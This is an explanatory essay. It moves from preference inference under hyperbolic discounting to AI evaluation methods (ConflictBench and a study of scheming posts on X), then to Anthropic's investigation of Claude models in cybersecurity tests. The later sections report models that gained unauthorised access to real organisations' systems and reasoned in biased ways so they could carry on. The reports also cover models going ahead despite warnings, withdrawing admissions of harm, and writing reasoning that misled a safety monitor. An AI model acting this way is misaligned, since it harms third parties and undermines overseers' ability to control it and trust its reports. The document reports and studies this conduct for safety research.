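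Another experiment tested what happens when an algorithm that infers preferences leaves out time conflict. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishes it on the last possible day. After six days, an algorithm that allowed only for random slips assigned a very high probability to her hardly caring about the task, because a rational agent would do it immediately or never. When she finally did it, the algorithm attributed all her behavior to randomness and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

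Long plans make such mistakes harder to notice. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. One that accounts for the goal could get all 100 right, but a couple of small errors about how the work leads to the goal would leave it with the worse record. If developers judge the two only by their predictions, they may choose the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants. A savings assistant could similarly infer that a client who has put money aside every month for years likes making transfers.

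### What choices leave open even when the model is right

An observer with the correct model of an agent may still be unable to tell from its behaviour what would be best for it. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, even for an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the agent discounts, how randomly it acts and whether it foresees its own changes of mind.

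In one of their examples, joining a gym costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and enjoying the results one step later is worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, they value the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated one doesn't join.

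Now suppose another naive person enjoys joining, which is worth 1 to them, but exercising has no benefit for them and is worth −1. The first person assigns the same values to joining and exercising, so both people join and go home. Even if they choose with some randomness, they will make each choice at the same rate, because the rates depend only on the differences in value between their options. Yet an adviser who gave every step full weight would tell the first person to exercise, for a total of 13, and the second not to.

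Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very general. In almost any task that must end after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in a non-exponential discounter but makes a different plan best under some other way of discounting. An assistant that learned a client's values from her impulsive choices and then planned patiently on her behalf could easily choose the wrong plan.

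The proof covers one fixed set of choices, so adding a new choice may help. Suppose each of the two gym members had to make a binding decision today about whether to exercise next time. The one who would benefit would value exercising at −8 + 10 = 2 and agree, while the other would value it at −0.5 and refuse. Questions about the future are therefore useful if the answer commits the person to something.

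### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

Even a clear reversal of preference need not come from a time conflict. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a perfectly patient agent that gives equal weight to every date but finds distant events harder to picture. It combines its blurred impression of a benefit, *s*, with the average for benefits of that kind, μ:

$$\text{estimate}=\mu+D(t)\,(s-\mu) \qquad\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}$$

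The further away a benefit is, the less weight the agent gives to its impression of that benefit and the more it gives to the average. If the variance of the error in its impressions grows in proportion to the delay *t*, the weight on the impression is exactly hyperbolic, *D*(*t*) = 1/(1 + α*t*), where α is the variance of that error at a delay of one step divided by the variance of such benefits.

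Suppose α is 1 and the average benefit is zero. The agent then tends to reverse its preferences like the hyperbolic agent described earlier, usually taking 100 today over 150 tomorrow but preferring to wait when the same choice is ten days ahead. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard model of discounting to this agent's choices would recover a hyperbolic discount function, although the agent doesn't discount at all.

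This agent makes a competence error that looks like a time preference. Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. On a scale of harm, swerving rates 2 and hitting this hole rates 4, but most potholes rate only about 1 and she can't see this one well. If she gives her impression a tenth of the weight and the average pothole the rest, she estimates the harm at 1.3 and drives on. She hits the hole because she misjudged it, not because she didn't care about the near future.

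The two diagnoses call for different remedies. An agent with poor foresight doesn't want to bind itself, because it expects to see more clearly later. But naive agents also refuse to bind themselves, so refusal doesn't separate the two. A better test is whether better information makes the agent more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which people divided work between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to think first chose more patiently, with a discount rate 16 percentage points lower. But the hour might also have allowed an impulse to fade. In another study they cite, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a similar one that resembled foraging. It would be odd for an animal's real preferences to change that much with the presentation. If the savings client keeps spending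 because she can't picture her old age, a clear estimate of her future income may help her more than a locked account.

### Two rules for doubtful cases

Researchers who test or monitor AI systems need some rule for cases they can't fully explain. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) places AI agents in 150 simulated dilemmas and gives each run two scores. In many of the dilemmas, protecting people or being honest with them would end the agent's own operation. Task success depends only on whether the outcome was good for the people involved. Alignment success depends on whether the agent consistently put people first, whatever the outcome. A judge based on GPT-5 decides this mainly from the agent's written reasoning. An agent that tried to save workers from an explosion but ran out of time would fail on task success and pass on alignment success.

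In text-only runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 35% for task success and 47% for alignment success, so at least 12 percentage points of its failures came from a lack of ability, if the judge scored the runs correctly. In the scenarios where an agent could protect itself by deceiving people, the two scores differed by less than 4 points for every model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such failures come mostly from bad values. They also designed most tasks to need only about three actions, which leaves less room for poor planning.

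*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for signs of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. A language model scored the posts, with instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary error. A post counted if it scored at least 5 out of 9, which required an explanation related to scheming to be more plausible than an ordinary one. Of 183,420 posts that passed a first filter, 895 reached that score. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, of which 516 had the minimum score of 5. The total includes open disobedience and other behaviour that falls short of scheming.

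An unclear case could therefore get opposite verdicts. ConflictBench requires evidence that an agent put people first, so an agent that doesn't mention them may count as misaligned. Shaffer Shane and colleagues require evidence against the agent, so they may miss a scheming agent whose actions look like a mistake. Each rule suits its purpose. Zhao and colleagues built their scenarios and know what the agent could see and do, whereas a screenshot on X usually lacks that context. Real cases also seem to be rare among the posts. If the scoring model had wrongly labelled 1% of the filtered posts as incidents, that would have added about 1,800 false incidents, twice the total number it accepted.

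Both groups compared their automated scores with human judgement. The ConflictBench judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 sampled runs. On 52 test posts, the scoring model agreed with a human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the people judging ConflictBench assessed the same runs as the automated judge, including the agents' written reasoning. If that reasoning misrepresents why an agent acted, the people and the judge can agree and both be wrong. If written reasoning stopped being a reliable guide, it would be harder to tell a blunder from a scheme, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that researchers could still monitor what agents do.

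### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its explanation of one set of failures within six weeks. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic described three such incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been pursuing their assigned task and had mostly wrongly believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real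 company.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish its task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

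The strongest evidence of bias is that the models recognised signs of a real system much less often in the middle of a task than fresh copies did when shown the same material. Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most, had treated only about 1% of the results of its actions as signs that it was on the real internet. Fresh copies that saw those results one at a time judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. For an unreleased research model, the figures were 31% and 66%.

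The researchers also reran parts of the incidents with one thing changed:

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | At one point it said that they might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a system was live on the public internet | It dropped its original approach in every run, but in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
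| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off in every run, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | It continued in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It continued in 23% of runs, usually just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer note from the user that access was prohibited | It stopped in every run |

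These results suggest a different diagnosis for each model. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but thought it had permission, and almost never questioned this. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Its main fault was a false belief, which it carelessly failed to check. The research model's actions depended on whether it thought the systems were real, but it was too ready to decide that they weren't. Anthropic was encouraged in July by this model's decision to stop, but the 5.5% figure implies that the decision was probably lucky. Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse, because making it more aware of possible harm hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable.

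A false belief usually indicates a competence error, but these beliefs were convenient for the models that held them. When the researchers gave the research model an explicit way to abandon its task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that pressure to finish helped produce the false belief, so better evidence alone might not have corrected it.

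Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when it was reminded of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The original prompt had not said which systems were off limits, so the reminder also gave the model a new rule. The result therefore shows that Mythos 5 would obey a clear and recent instruction. It does not show that the model had lost track of its original instructions, although the test of restating the goal, described earlier, would suggest that.

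### How reliable stated reasoning is

Anthropic still considers a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions the most trustworthy evidence, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its own results show that they can mislead. In 13% of its answers to a follow-up question, Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing real harm, and this rose to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When they asked why it was carrying on despite admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

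The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its steps, and in 44 of these the tools found signs that it represented those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output can include fabricated details. It found no clear sign that the model was knowingly lying. A model can give an honest account of its reasoning and still be wrong about what is driving its behaviour.

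Written reasoning can also mislead another AI system. A monitor that Anthropic uses to find dangerous behaviour after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor therefore classed the actions as harmless. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the reasoning had not described the harm. A judge like the one in ConflictBench could be misled by the reasoning or miss harm without it, so it would be worth having the judge score each run both ways.

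When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was fake, so a simulation can't fully show whether they would behave better if the systems were real.

Anthropic left some exercises out of the training for Mythos 5's final version, including ones that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. When it trained another version with more exercises of this kind, biased reasoning fell. This suggests that the bias was a disposition that training could change, not just a reasonable response to a misleading prompt. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has agreed to let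 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and a wider set of transcripts.
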